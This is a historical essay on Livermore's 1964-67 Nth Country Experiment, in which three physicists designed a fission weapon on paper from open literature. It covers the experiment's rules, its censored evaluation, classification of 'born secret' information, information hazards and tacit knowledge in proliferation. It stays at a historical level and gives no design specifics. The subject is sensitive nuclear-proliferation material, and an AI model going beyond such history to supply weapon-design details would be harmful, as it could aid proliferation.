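# The Nth Country Experiment: designing a nuclear weapon from open literature

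## How the experiment was set up and run

In the Nth Country Experiment, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory asked three young physicists without access to classified information to design a credible nuclear weapon. The laboratory, in Livermore, California, designed nuclear weapons for the United States. The physicists worked from published literature between May 1964 and April 1967, and nobody built or exploded anything.

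The experiment is named after the "Nth country problem", the question of which further countries, and how many, could acquire nuclear weapons. When only the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had the bomb, the State Department's *OIR Contribution to NIE 100-6-57* (1957) dealt with the "fourth country" problem, the question of who would be next. France became the fourth with its first test in February 1960. According to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), the "fourth country" then became the "Nth country" because no one could foresee how many new nuclear states would appear.

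President Kennedy (1963) gave the best-known warning about the spread of nuclear weapons in *The President's News Conference*, saying that the four nuclear powers might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He pictured a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25 nuclear-armed nations, and called that "the greatest possible danger and hazard". Kennedy was defending his pursuit of a treaty to ban nuclear tests. His intelligence agencies were less worried. In a June 1963 estimate, which the National Security Archive has published, they expected no widespread proliferation over the next ten years, even though a growing number of countries would have the capability. The Livermore experiment examined only one part of a country's ability to build a weapon, and did not address the politics, money and enemies that affect whether it will.

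Little is known about why the laboratory undertook the experiment. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, says the decisions behind it still need study. Popular accounts have credited the military, including Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), which says Pentagon officials launched the project. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, had already corrected a similar claim about the US Army. Livermore belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and civilian scientists managed it.

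### The operating rules

The main record of the experiment is *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), a collection of papers. Its editor, W. J. Frank, was a veteran Livermore weapon designer who coordinated the laboratory's answers to the physicists' questions. His preface divides the technical task of a would-be nuclear power into producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a weapon needs, and designing the weapon. The experiment covered only the design task, which was narrowed further by rules that Frank's colleague A. J. Hudgins set down in a memorandum at the start.

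Hudgins asked for "an explosive with a militarily significant yield" but gave no figure. The designers were to imagine a device that, built in small numbers, would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, confirm that the designers never received any other definition. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, takes the phrase to mean a dozen kilotons or so. A much weaker explosion could satisfy a terrorist, as Wellerstein points out, but it would not have met this requirement, which was written with governments in mind.

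The designers could use only unclassified sources, because the experiment was meant to test whether a nuclear weapon could be designed from them. Under the rules, they were to use "any means available" to gather whatever public information seemed pertinent. Laboratory staff who did experiments for the designers also had to rely on information and techniques from the open literature.

They also had to record where everything came from. Hudgins wanted the experiment run so that every unclassified source could be explicitly identified, with as much of the progress as possible on paper. Without such a trail, a finished design would show only that three people inside a weapons laboratory had ended up knowing how to design a weapon. With it, a reader could in principle follow each idea back to a publication, a calculation or the designers' own reasoning. (The public cannot do this, since government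 reviewers have withheld the bibliography.)

All communication about the substance of the work also had to be in writing. An informal committee of Livermore staff oversaw the experiment, and the stated reason for the rule was to keep the committee from disturbing it "in a casual or unrecorded manner". The designers could ask for computations or literature searches, but each request had to state the problem, the boundary conditions and the result desired, so the designers had to frame the problem themselves. They later said that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem.

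The most generous rule was that the three physicists should assume any material could be made in any shape. Hudgins explained that this removed fabrication and procurement from the experiment. A real programme would have had to find machinists and suppliers, and might have had to change the design when a part proved too hard to make. The rules therefore limited the experiment to the intellectual work of design, and its result shows little about manufacturing.

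US law makes nuclear weapon design information secret from the moment anyone creates it, so the designers held security clearances and had to lock up their notebooks, even though they had deduced the contents from public sources.

### The designers

David Dobson and David Pipkorn arrived at Livermore in 1964 as postdoctoral researchers. Robert Selden, an Army officer assigned to the laboratory as a research associate, joined them in March 1965. All three had received their doctorates in physics in 1964. Dobson wrote his thesis at Berkeley on beta decay and the magnetic moment of a light atomic nucleus. Pipkorn, at the University of Illinois, studied the Mössbauer effect in iron under very high pressure. Physicists use this effect to investigate solids through the gamma rays that their nuclei absorb and emit. Selden, at the University of Wisconsin, studied how superfluid helium behaves a few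 degrees above absolute zero.

Before they learned how their design had fared, Dobson and Selden recorded what they had known at the start. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics or in hydrodynamics, the physics of flowing matter. He had taught himself some nuclear physics for his thesis, had once seen a chain reaction modelled with mousetraps and ping-pong balls, and knew in outline that there were two ways to set off a fission bomb. His wife had worked at Livermore as a chemistry technician until 1961, and through her job he knew that the chemists there analysed bomb debris, but not what they learned from it.

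Selden had a little more coursework but a little less general knowledge. He had taken one semester of experimental nuclear physics, a small part of it on fission, from a professor who had been at Los Alamos during the war. The Army had given him a three-hour presentation on the effects of nuclear weapons. He knew of the simpler method of assembling a bomb but, as far as he could remember, had not heard of the other. He knew "absolutely nothing" about explosives beyond the name TNT. When a Livermore scientist interviewed him for the post, Selden tried hard to show all the nuclear physics he knew, and found it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little it was. He understood why only when he heard about the experiment. The only information on Pipkorn's background is second-hand. He had told Selden that he had no experience directly related to nuclear explosive design.

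The men were novices at weapon design but professionals at physics and at research in general. The operating rules refer to "a few well trained people". The headline in Nautilus wrongly calls them students, though each had finished his doctorate. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) describes them in its summary line as "three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge", which is an overstatement for Dobson, whose thesis was in nuclear physics, and somewhat of one for Selden.

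When officials later asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done it, he said he didn't think so, according to the National Security Archive. Livermore was selective in hiring physicists, he explained, and even more selective in choosing postdoctoral researchers, looking for people who had shown they could do independent research. He said these three were in the top quartile of US physics PhDs. In the same briefing, they were also described as typical of the PhD physicists Livermore hired, who arrived without training in hydrodynamics or much knowledge of reactors. Both descriptions can be true because Livermore hired so selectively.

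Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, has a hunch that the three postdocs lacked the combined skills to design such a weapon with much confidence that it would work. He says that three physicists with more seniority and some engineering and chemistry might have managed it. The biographies are slight evidence against his hunch, since Dobson's first degree was in chemistry and Pipkorn's in electrical engineering. But an undergraduate degree provides far less than the practical experience Wellerstein has in mind, and Pipkorn left the project before its last year.

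Besides their training, the designers had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be built, which the scientists at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory had not known for certain. They also had two decades of published work to read. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes Selden's account of the method, which begins "You just go to the library". Dobson added that the literature greatly reduced the need for preliminary experiments.

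### The committee and the risk of hints

The committee at Livermore acted as the support staff that a country with a weapons programme would give its designers to run calculations and carry out experiments. When the designers wanted a measurement or a computation, they sent a written request, and Frank coordinated the written reply. They received the results of the laboratory's calculations but never the computer codes.

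This support staff already knew the answers, so their reactions could reveal to the designers that an idea was wrong. Dobson and colleagues name "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" as the leaks that the laboratory was trying to avoid, which is why it isolated the designers from the rest of the staff and let them deal only with Hudgins. The committee also decided not to volunteer information. Frank compared its conduct to that of a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether this road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

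The designers complained that these precautions made them spend a great deal of time wording requests and interpreting the answers. They knew that their "support groups" were senior scientists at the laboratory where they hoped to be respected, so in the first year and a half they postponed some questions and dropped others to avoid looking foolish. Frank conceded that they had missed the "vital feedback process" of defending their ideas before colleagues with different skills. A real national team would have had that feedback and would probably have worked faster because of it. However, few small countries in 1964 could have given their designers computers like Livermore's or a staff so capable of answering precise questions soundly.

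The committee's silence did not prevent Dobson and Selden from picking up information elsewhere on the site, so they logged every occasion when this might have happened. They were scrupulous, listing even the buildings they had entered and the open days they had attended. All three participants went to a talk on the weapons programme for employees' families, where the lecturer announced that he would try to say nothing useful to any Nth country that might be listening. When Dobson moved into a new office, a colleague assumed that he had come to learn about nuclear explosives and started to tell him something about thermonuclear weapons. Dobson cut him off and left. Selden once heard someone drawing on a blackboard next door and the word "detonation", and he left too. When he explained this to the speaker later that day, the speaker told him that listening would probably have disqualified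 him. On another evening, a colleague who had kept a classified document out too late asked the pair to lock it in their safe. They locked it away in its envelope and never found out what it was.

Some possible leaks were subtler and depended on what a remark or action implied. A department secretary once rushed round collecting the notices for a seminar because they had gone out before anyone had declassified them. The designers inferred that the topic mattered to the laboratory. Dobson observed that the remarks he had overheard were possible leaks only because he knew the speakers understood weapon design.

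The designers reported that they had seen no classified information apart from the documents they wrote themselves, and the surviving log entries do not show the secret of the design leaking through casual conversation. But the log depends on the designers' own memory and judgement, and the government has removed several entries from the public version, including an entire section on a possible leak in the published literature. The log shows that the designers took the risk of leaks seriously, but an outsider cannot fully check how well they avoided them.

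### Three years instead of one

The laboratory spent a year planning the experiment. The rules were ready in April 1964, and Dobson and Pipkorn began in May. They had agreed to spend half their time on the experiment and the rest on ordinary research. By the end of 1964 they had chosen to design a plutonium implosion weapon instead of a simpler gun-type one. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, later said that this was a logical preference for a scientist, but that a real government might have cared more about "quick results".

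The first year and a half went slowly. The three men tended to work separately and sometimes duplicated each other's work, and they admitted that they worked hardest when the committee had asked to see their notebooks. By December 1965 they had a first complete design on paper. The rules let them decide when they were finished, so they could have stopped there, but they wanted to complete certain calculations first and thought they could submit a final design in "a month or two".

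The designers took most of another year to finish. They had a first version of the final design in April 1966, settled on the final design in September, and completed the full report in December. By their own account, they "continued to greatly underestimate" throughout 1966 how much time they still needed. At one point they tried to save time by not making a request to the committee, but then spent considerably longer satisfying themselves that their own estimates were good enough. They wrote that they would have submitted the 1965 design had they known how long the work would take. The extra year therefore came from their own standard for the design and from misjudging how long it would take to meet it. A government in a hurry might have stopped earlier with a cruder design.

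Calendar time gives a poor idea of the effort, since for much of the period the work was part-time. The usual figure is three man-years, and the shares that the designers reported bear it out:

| Designer | May 1964 to December 1965 (about 1.5 years) | 1966 (1 year) | Man-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobson | quarter time | half time | 0.875 |
| Pipkorn | half time | none | 0.75 |
| Selden | full time for the last half-year | full time | 1.5 |
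| Total | | | 3.125 |

Other passages of Frank's report give different shares. According to the preface and the chronology, Dobson started at half time, and Selden's biographical sketch says he worked full time from March 1965, which would mean ten months of full-time work that year instead of six. Those figures bring the total to about 3.8. The table is probably the better guide for Dobson, because he agreed to half time at the start but later reported working a quarter of his time.

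It is less certain how much of this time went into design rather than writing. In the 1967 report, the designers estimated that preparing their final report took about four months, or half a man-year. Two years later, Dobson and colleagues wrote that "almost half" of the three man-years went into the final report and other documentation, which would be nearly one and a half man-years. The second figure covers more kinds of paperwork, which may explain some of the difference. Subtracting the writing time leaves about 2.6 man-years for design by the first estimate, or about 1.6 by the second. The designers warned against a simple subtraction, however, because writing the report had clarified their ideas and improved their understanding.

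The designers made their last corrections in March 1967. The laboratory then evaluated the design on paper and by computer, which it called a hypothetical test, and formally ended the experiment on 10 April. The committee gave the designers a small party to celebrate "N = 6", with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". The number was six because China had become the fifth nuclear power when it tested a bomb in 1964, a few months after the experiment began. The committee's joke assumed that the design would have worked, but some later readers of the censored record have not been willing to assume this.

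## Whether the design would have worked

Livermore's full assessment of the design is still secret. The laboratory produced four reports on the experiment: the designers' complete account of their design and its physics, Frank's summary, the written correspondence between the designers and the committee, and a final report on the briefings that Dobson and Selden later gave to officials. The National Security Archive has published the summary and the briefings report, but government reviewers had deleted most of the technical text.

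According to Burr, the Energy Department partly declassified the summary in 1995, in response to a freedom-of-information request from the Archive. Wellerstein dates the declassification to 2003, but that was when the summary attracted attention. That year the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the *Guardian* ran articles based on interviews with the designers, and the Archive then publicised the document.

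Frank's preface summarised the experiment's conclusions in two statements. The reviewers removed both, along with a third conclusion that drew on cost estimates. Burr thinks the department did not want to make anyone more confident of designing a bomb. Reviewers with that motive would probably have cut the verdict whatever it was, since explaining why a design failed could help the next designer as much as explaining why it worked. The deletions are therefore not evidence of whether the design would have worked.

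Even an uncensored summary would leave gaps, because Frank omitted the designers' physics and their section on testing, which are both in the full design report. In September 2019 Durso (2019) requested that report from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the weapons laboratories. An official replied that the agency had found it but that the declassification review would take "quite a long time", and asked whether the published summary would do instead. Durso asked for the review to go ahead. In September 2025 the public page for the request still listed it as awaiting a response.

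The Archive made the briefings report public in January 2025, posting it with a State Department notice of one of the briefings. By then the Archive had appealed against the deletions, arguing that the reviewers might have withheld facts that the department had already released in the summary. The appeal was still open at the time.

### What the newspapers reported

The *Guardian*'s June 2003 headline, "How Two Students Built an A-Bomb", was inaccurate. There were three designers, none of them was a student and, as Wellerstein objects, they did not build a bomb "in any sense of the term". The newspaper also called the experiment a US Army project, a mistake that Burr corrected a week later. The Independent's *First take some uranium* likewise credited the US military, and added that the designers never learned whether anyone had built their device.

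Some of this confusion has an innocent explanation. Frank himself called Dobson and Pipkorn "post-graduate students" in his preface, although the biographical sketches in the same volume list their positions as postdoctoral. People may have thought the Army was in charge because Selden held an Army commission.

Other claims from 2003 are harder to check because they concern the quality of the design. According to the summary line of Stober's article, the experiment showed that three postdocs "could design a working atom bomb". Burr, drawing on the press interviews, reported that the device would have had as much explosive force as the Hiroshima bomb. Both statements went further than the evidence public at the time.

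### The hypothetical test

The designers specified which measurements they would want to make before and during a hypothetical test. According to Dobson and colleagues, the laboratory's test group then told the designers to assume that the test had taken place and gave them results, which have been deleted. In February 1967, two months before the imaginary explosion, the predicted yield, meaning the energy the weapon would release, had changed. Frank joked that such last-minute changes were traditional.

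Eby and Germain took the design through what they called "the usual sequence" of Livermore calculations, using computer codes that the experiment's designers had never had. The laboratory also had long experience of real nuclear tests. According to Wellerstein, American and Soviet weapon designers could trust their equations because they had adjusted them to the results of a great many explosions. The experiment's designers had no such results. The laboratory's evaluation is therefore much better evidence than their own calculations, though weaker than an actual explosion would have been.

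### Evidence that it would have worked

In the text that Frank published, the designers judged their final design "credible without a test". This was a bold claim for an implosion weapon, because the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had been confident enough to leave their gun-type bomb untested, but they tested implosion in July 1945 before the United States used it. The designers saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing. They made these judgements before the laboratory had told them its results, so the passage shows only what they believed.

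Frank's statement, which became public in 2025, carries more weight. Introducing the briefing in 1968, he told audiences that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the laboratory had carried it out using only unclassified sources, and "it was successful". Almost everything else was secret. He had just described the goal as a credible design with a militarily significant yield, so he probably meant that the laboratory thought the design had met that goal. The questions that Dobson and colleagues collected from the briefings support this reading. They include whether the laboratory had been surprised at the "successful outcome" and what it would have done if the experiment had not succeeded. Frank's answers to both are almost entirely missing from the public version.

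Robert Fulton, of the State Department's Office of Politico-Military Affairs, had heard the briefing at the Atomic Energy Commission and was arranging another for 13 December 1967. He told colleagues in a notice, quoted by the National Security Archive, that the three physicists had "succeeded in achieving a workable nuclear weapons design". The notice confirms that officials left the briefing believing the design would work, but it is not an independent assessment, because Fulton had learned this from the people who ran the experiment.

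The only public indication of the yield is Dobson's recollection, which he gave to the *Guardian* and Wellerstein quotes. Dobson said that after the final presentation at Livermore, Frank told the pair that their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang" and, when they asked how impressive, that it was "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

Dobson was speaking some 35 years after the event, and the laboratory's record contradicts part of the story. In 1969 Dobson and colleagues wrote that the laboratory had given the designers the test results in April 1967, before the briefings began. Frank also announced the experiment's success in his introduction, immediately before Dobson and Selden spoke. So they can hardly have waited until the end of the tour to hear that they had succeeded, and the "radio silence" that Nautilus describes after they submitted the design cannot be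 right.

The recollection may still be partly right. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, citing Stober, reports that the two men inferred their success from their audiences' reactions, because civilian officials looked stunned while weapon scientists did not look surprised. This suggests that for some time no one told them plainly whether they had succeeded. The laboratory asked the briefing audiences not to reveal classified information in their questions, so that the designers would remain "unclassified". It may also have given the designers simulated measurements in 1967 and left them to work out what these meant. In that case, Frank's remark could have been the first candid comparison with a real weapon that they heard, even though they already had the test results.

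The comparison is vague in any case. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT. If "the same order of magnitude" means within a factor of three, Frank's remark covers any yield from 5 to 45 kilotons.

### The critique and Wellerstein's doubts

The case against the design rests mainly on a few sentences by Eby and Germain that survive in Frank's summary. They wrote that the laboratory's detailed calculations "disagree with both of these numbers", but the reviewers have deleted the numbers. Eby and Germain could not reconstruct the designers' predictions from the data in the sections they had. They complained that the designers had not estimated how much one effect would change the yield, and had not really given reasons for a belief about how the explosion would develop. The designers had admitted that they had very little firm information about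 their device's criticality (the conditions in which it would sustain a chain reaction), and Eby and Germain agreed. Their most damaging judgement, which follows another deletion, was that confidence in the expected yield seemed "unwarranted" in light of "this extreme sensitivity". They then mentioned a further reason to predict the yield conservatively.

The surviving judgements concern the size of the explosion and the reasons given for predicting it. Eby and Germain do not predict anywhere in the public text that the device would fail to explode. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History goes further than the public text when it concludes that they "had little confidence in the success" of the experiment, and that open sources could not tell the designers whether the device would sustain a chain reaction at all. It is also unclear whether the laboratory's numbers were higher or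 lower than the designers', although the call for conservatism suggests that the designers had been too optimistic. Some of the criticism may have been out of date. According to an opening note, the analysis of one part of the weapon referred to an early version of the final design, and the designers were still making corrections in March 1967.

Wellerstein based his 2012 argument on the same sentences. He found nothing in the summary to imply that anyone except the postdocs expected the design to work as planned, and concluded that "we have no evidence that it was a success". He did not claim to know that it was a failure, but guessed that it would have yielded no more than a few kilotons, "if anything". He thought the hardest part of designing a bomb after the Manhattan Project was being confident in the design, and noted that critics had raised the same objection to the homemade designs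 of John Aristotle Phillips and Dimitri Rotow in the 1970s. He called the comparison with Hiroshima in Dobson's recollection a "fairly empty phrase".

This was a reasonable reading of the record in 2012, but the first part no longer holds, because Frank had seen the evaluation and told cleared audiences that the experiment had succeeded. Wellerstein commented on the new release in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, but neither repeated nor withdrew his doubt. He was more interested in whether the designers had reached their bomb by a different route from the one Los Alamos took, which the deletions also conceal.

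### Three claims about the design

Frank edited the volume in which the critique appeared, and Dobson and colleagues describe that volume as containing the committee's evaluation of the design. He therefore knew what Eby and Germain had found when he announced a success the following year, and must have thought that the faults did not change the overall result. His statement and the critique seem to conflict, but they are consistent if one separates three claims that popular accounts tend to merge.

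The design would probably have produced a nuclear explosion. Frank's statement, Fulton's notice and Dobson's recollection all support this, though all three probably go back to the same evaluation, and nothing in the surviving critique contradicts it. The explosion would probably also have been large enough for the laboratory to consider it militarily significant, because that was part of the goal. The lower end of the range in Frank's remark is below the dozen kilotons that Wellerstein has in mind, so whether the yield would have been militarily significant depends largely on a threshold that the laboratory never stated.

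It is much more doubtful whether the weapon would have given the yield that its designers predicted. Their prediction, the laboratory's figure and the gap between them are not public. If the yield was one of the two numbers that Eby and Germain disputed, the prediction was wrong by the laboratory's calculations. If not, the prediction might have been close, but perhaps only by luck.

A design can work even if its designers lack good reasons to expect it to, so their confidence is a separate matter. Eby and Germain thought the confidence in the yield was unwarranted, and no public document contains a reply. Unwarranted confidence would be a serious weakness for a real government, which would have no Livermore to check the work before it relied on the weapon. But a government could test a weapon, learn from a disappointing explosion and change the design, whereas the designers treated the test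 as the end of the experiment. They remarked in Frank's summary that submitting a final design was in one sense harder than preparing for a test in which they took part, because taking part would have given them feedback and let them make changes along the way.

### One team and its own judges

The experiment was also a limited test by ordinary scientific standards. Only one team took part, so if its design would have worked, that shows such a team could succeed, but not how often similar teams would. There was no comparison group, such as a team without Livermore's computers or one of less accomplished physicists, so nobody can say how much of the result came from the open literature and how much from the designers' ability or the laboratory's calculations. And since nobody built the device, the evaluation could not reveal faults that appear only in real parts.

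The judges worked for the laboratory that had chosen the designers and answered their requests. They had also set no minimum yield in advance, so they could decide afterwards what counted as success. Eby and Germain's criticisms suggest that the evaluation was serious, but outsiders would have been better placed to judge the design. Some outsiders had the chance to do so. The distribution list in Frank's summary includes Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, and Donald Hornig, the president's science adviser, and the designers gave their final briefing at both Los Alamos and Livermore. The published records include no assessment by any of these outsiders.

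Selden later learned enough to judge the design himself. After the briefings he joined Livermore's fission weapon group, and in March 1969, after almost half a year there, he wrote an epilogue to the report by Dobson and colleagues, looking back on the experiment. The reviewers have deleted all but its opening paragraph.

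## What the result says about keeping weapon knowledge secret

Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden worked only from public sources and their own reasoning, but their notes became secret as they wrote them. Someone remarked that the briefing on their design should be classified as "Unclassified-Restricted Data". According to Dobson and colleagues, Frank repeated the remark to his audiences but added that the law made the briefing Secret-Restricted Data even though it came from unclassified sources.

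Congress created the legal category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers information about designing, making and using nuclear weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate energy, except for what the government has specifically released. Most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data is called "born classified" because it is secret without such a decision, no matter who develops it. The designers therefore needed security clearances to keep working with their own ideas. Their clearances did not entitle them to read Livermore's files, which they had to avoid under the rules of the experiment.

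### Why a list of public documents can be secret

Before the experiment's reports were released, reviewers removed the designers' bibliography and all discussion of the publications the designers had used, even though those publications were unclassified. The official reason was that the reports contained Restricted Data. The National Security Archive infers that the reviewers did not want to help anyone develop nuclear weapons.

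A reading list could do that because choosing the right documents is a large part of the work. The designers had spent years learning which publications were useful, and their list would spare a reader much of that search. Their comments might help even more. At the briefings, people asked them whether any document had been "particularly misleading" and what they would now tell their spies to steal. Full answers would have pointed out errors and gaps in the public literature, and the reviewers deleted both answers.

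The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for this kind of danger, a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* and found no clear line between safe and dangerous information. Much of it can serve both medicine and weapons, and new results often add only a little to what is already public. They suggest asking how much a piece of information adds to what people can already find, and who is likely to use it. A dangerous project may need several pieces of information. The pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous, but any one piece is less hazardous while many others are missing.

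By this reasoning, how dangerous the bibliography is depends on who reads it. A government with good physicists could repeat the search, so the list would only save it time. A small group might never manage the search. Lewis and colleagues warn that publicising even facts that an expert would easily rediscover can be risky when there are many unsophisticated bad actors. But a small group would probably also lack most of the other things it needed for a weapon, including the fissile material.

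Secrecy can also make it harder for outsiders to check findings and build on them. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed existing antitoxins did not work against it. This limited the number of groups that could develop a treatment. When other laboratories eventually examined the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy around the Livermore design has had a similar but milder effect. Outsiders have argued about the design's quality for more than 20 years without being able to check it.

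Trying to suppress information late can even draw attention to it. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to print Howard Morland's conjectures about how hydrogen bombs work, and the Energy Department went to court to stop it. In a 1995 article, reprinted almost unchanged in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi write that the attempt failed, drew attention to Morland's article and in effect confirmed some of his guesses, and that collecting information about the hydrogen bomb became a libertarian cause. A law that can make private reasoning secret is much easier to enforce inside a laboratory than outside it.

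### How little was left to protect

Frank reminded his audiences that, after the Second World War, many people believed the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the most important secret was already out. In 1945 testimony that Burr quotes, he said the big secret was that "the thing went off", which had told the world's scientists more than anything else could.

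Later programmes support Groves. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that Britain's 1952 test encouraged France by suggesting that a bomb was easier to develop than the French had assumed, and that China's 1964 test did the same for developing countries. Classification also could not take back the public knowledge that two fissile materials and two methods of setting off the explosion had worked. A new programme could therefore concentrate on one route, whereas the United States had needed to pursue several at once.

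The designers thought wartime Los Alamos had the advantage over them in staff, experience and motivation. Their own advantages were this knowledge and the scientific literature published since 1945. Governments had encouraged some of this publication. The *Guardian* article excerpted in Make's *How to build an A-bomb* notes the irony that the designers drew on material from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to promote civilian nuclear power.

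The design would probably have worked. If so, secrecy did not stop three able physicists from producing a basic fission design in about three man-years. Secrecy may still have slowed them down, but the experiment cannot show by how much, because no second team worked with access to the classified information.

Both designers who finished the project continued to worry about its implications, and the National Security Archive reports that they were concerned about nuclear terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dobson left weapons work to teach physics at Beloit College in Wisconsin. Selden spent his career in weapon development at Livermore and Los Alamos and became chief scientist of the US Air Force. He told Stober that whether terrorists could develop a nuclear weapon was "the key question of the time we live in", and thought it "certainly possible" for a group that was "really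 technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. His opinion deserves weight because of his later career, but that also means it is based on more than the experiment.

### What the design left out

The experiment is much less alarming as a measure of how easily a country could get a bomb, because its rules let the designers assume they could have any material in any shape. This removed the most expensive part of the problem. In an appendix to Frank's summary, C. R. Henry estimated what the imaginary country would have to spend to make five to ten weapons a year. The main expense was producing plutonium. A reactor and the plants to process its fuel would typically cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, in 1960s dollars. Both figures would be roughly ten times higher in today's money.

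Running the plants would mean paying several hundred people, so in a single year they would use about a hundred times as much labour as the whole design had taken. Many governments could have found the money, but they would have had trouble hiding the work. The United States had needed as many as 45,000 workers at a time to build its wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State.

This is why Burr and the National Security Archive both call access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, although they also defend keeping designs secret. Even a country with the material would still have to shape it, make the other parts and assemble the weapon, all without killing its own workers, as Wellerstein remarks. He considers it unwarranted, "if not actually misleading", to cite the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design.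 His doubts about the design now look too strong, but his point about manufacture does not depend on them.

### Skill that documents do not convey

Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people thought it much harder to transfer knowledge and understanding. MacKenzie and Spinardi develop this idea by distinguishing explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store in documents, from tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and perhaps cannot. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. People acquire tacit knowledge through practice and from those who already have it, so it spreads slowly and can die out.

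The two sociologists rely on three kinds of evidence. The first is the history of Los Alamos. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems of a bomb. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because practical tasks that had looked simple turned out to be hard. The three men in the Livermore experiment had roughly the job that Oppenheimer had in mind, without most of the work that occupied the rest of the Los Alamos staff.

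They also draw on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers said that even the best computer codes were approximations, and that they themselves relied on judgement that took years to develop. One interviewee, Art Hudgins of Livermore (presumably the A. J. Hudgins who wrote the experiment's rules), said that fully training a designer might take ten years. He had once tried to put his knowledge into a classified textbook and failed, because "it's too dynamic".

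The third kind of evidence is the record of other programmes. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but needed four years to produce a close copy. Britain, which had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, needed five. When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's files, yet its first two test weapons, in 1953, yielded far less than expected, and the first left its test tower standing.

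Each kind of evidence has weaknesses, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit. The Soviet and British teams also had to produce their fissile material, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Livermore had chosen to try something new instead of copying Los Alamos. The interviewees mostly worked on advanced weapons, and one of them said the physics of simpler weapons was "quite forgiving". Some also opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress the limits of calculation. The biggest problem for the argument is that the first tests of the overseas programmes the two sociologists examined in 1995 all seem to have succeeded, even where the scientists had little contact with an earlier programme.

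MacKenzie and Spinardi do not use the Livermore experiment as evidence for or against their argument. The closest they come is a remark that scientists awaiting clearance at the weapons laboratories had drafted "roughly feasible" designs from unclassified documents. Still, the experiment fits their argument fairly well. The designers used explicit knowledge to design a bomb that would probably have exploded, but Eby and Germain criticised the designers' confidence in its yield. Experienced designers say they learn to make that kind of judgement from tests and colleagues. The experiment also tested more than written knowledge, because the designers had learned how to do research during their doctorates and skilled laboratory staff carried out experiments for them.

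Written sources can also replace some tacit knowledge over time. In *Learning to build the bomb*, a 2007 *Physics Today* article, Alisa Carrigan used the distinction between written and tacit knowledge to explain how countries acquire a nuclear workforce. Shariati (2008), a physicist in Tehran, replied in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* that no permanent line separates the two. Carrigan had mentioned a practical trick as an example of tacit knowledge, and once the magazine had printed it, anyone could read it. Shariati added that people trained in basic science can work such things out for themselves, though with some delay. He thought it more useful to reduce the regional tensions that make countries want the bomb.

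Manufacturers can build skill into equipment as well. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis gives an example from biology. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, recalls that laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by the polymerase chain reaction, whereas they can now buy a machine for it. (AI models raise the question again, because a novice can ask them what to do when the written instructions fail.)

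Iraq's nuclear programme is the best test of this reply, and buying equipment did not solve everything there. From the mid-1970s Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly, spent heavily and bought much of what it needed from Western companies, but it had no weapon by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame much of this on a shortage of skilled people, although Israel had also bombed the reactor that might have supplied the plutonium. Dennis concludes, moderately, that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper", which fits the whole record. The delay gives other governments time to notice a programme and respond.

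### States, terrorists and a student

Governments usually want reliable weapons that they can keep producing. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that every well-documented programme since 1945 had treated its first bomb as a step towards a more sophisticated arsenal. The Livermore rules were written with such a government in mind. Frank described the problem as one facing a small nation that wanted ten to twenty weapons, and the designers preferred implosion partly because it offered more scope for future development.

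A terrorist group might accept a single crude weapon with a small and unpredictable yield. Wellerstein says such a group would therefore have little reason to choose a complicated implosion design. Its task would be easier than the one at Livermore, but it would have no weapons laboratory to run its calculations and no state to produce its fissile material. The experiment did not test these conditions, so it cannot show what a terrorist group could do.

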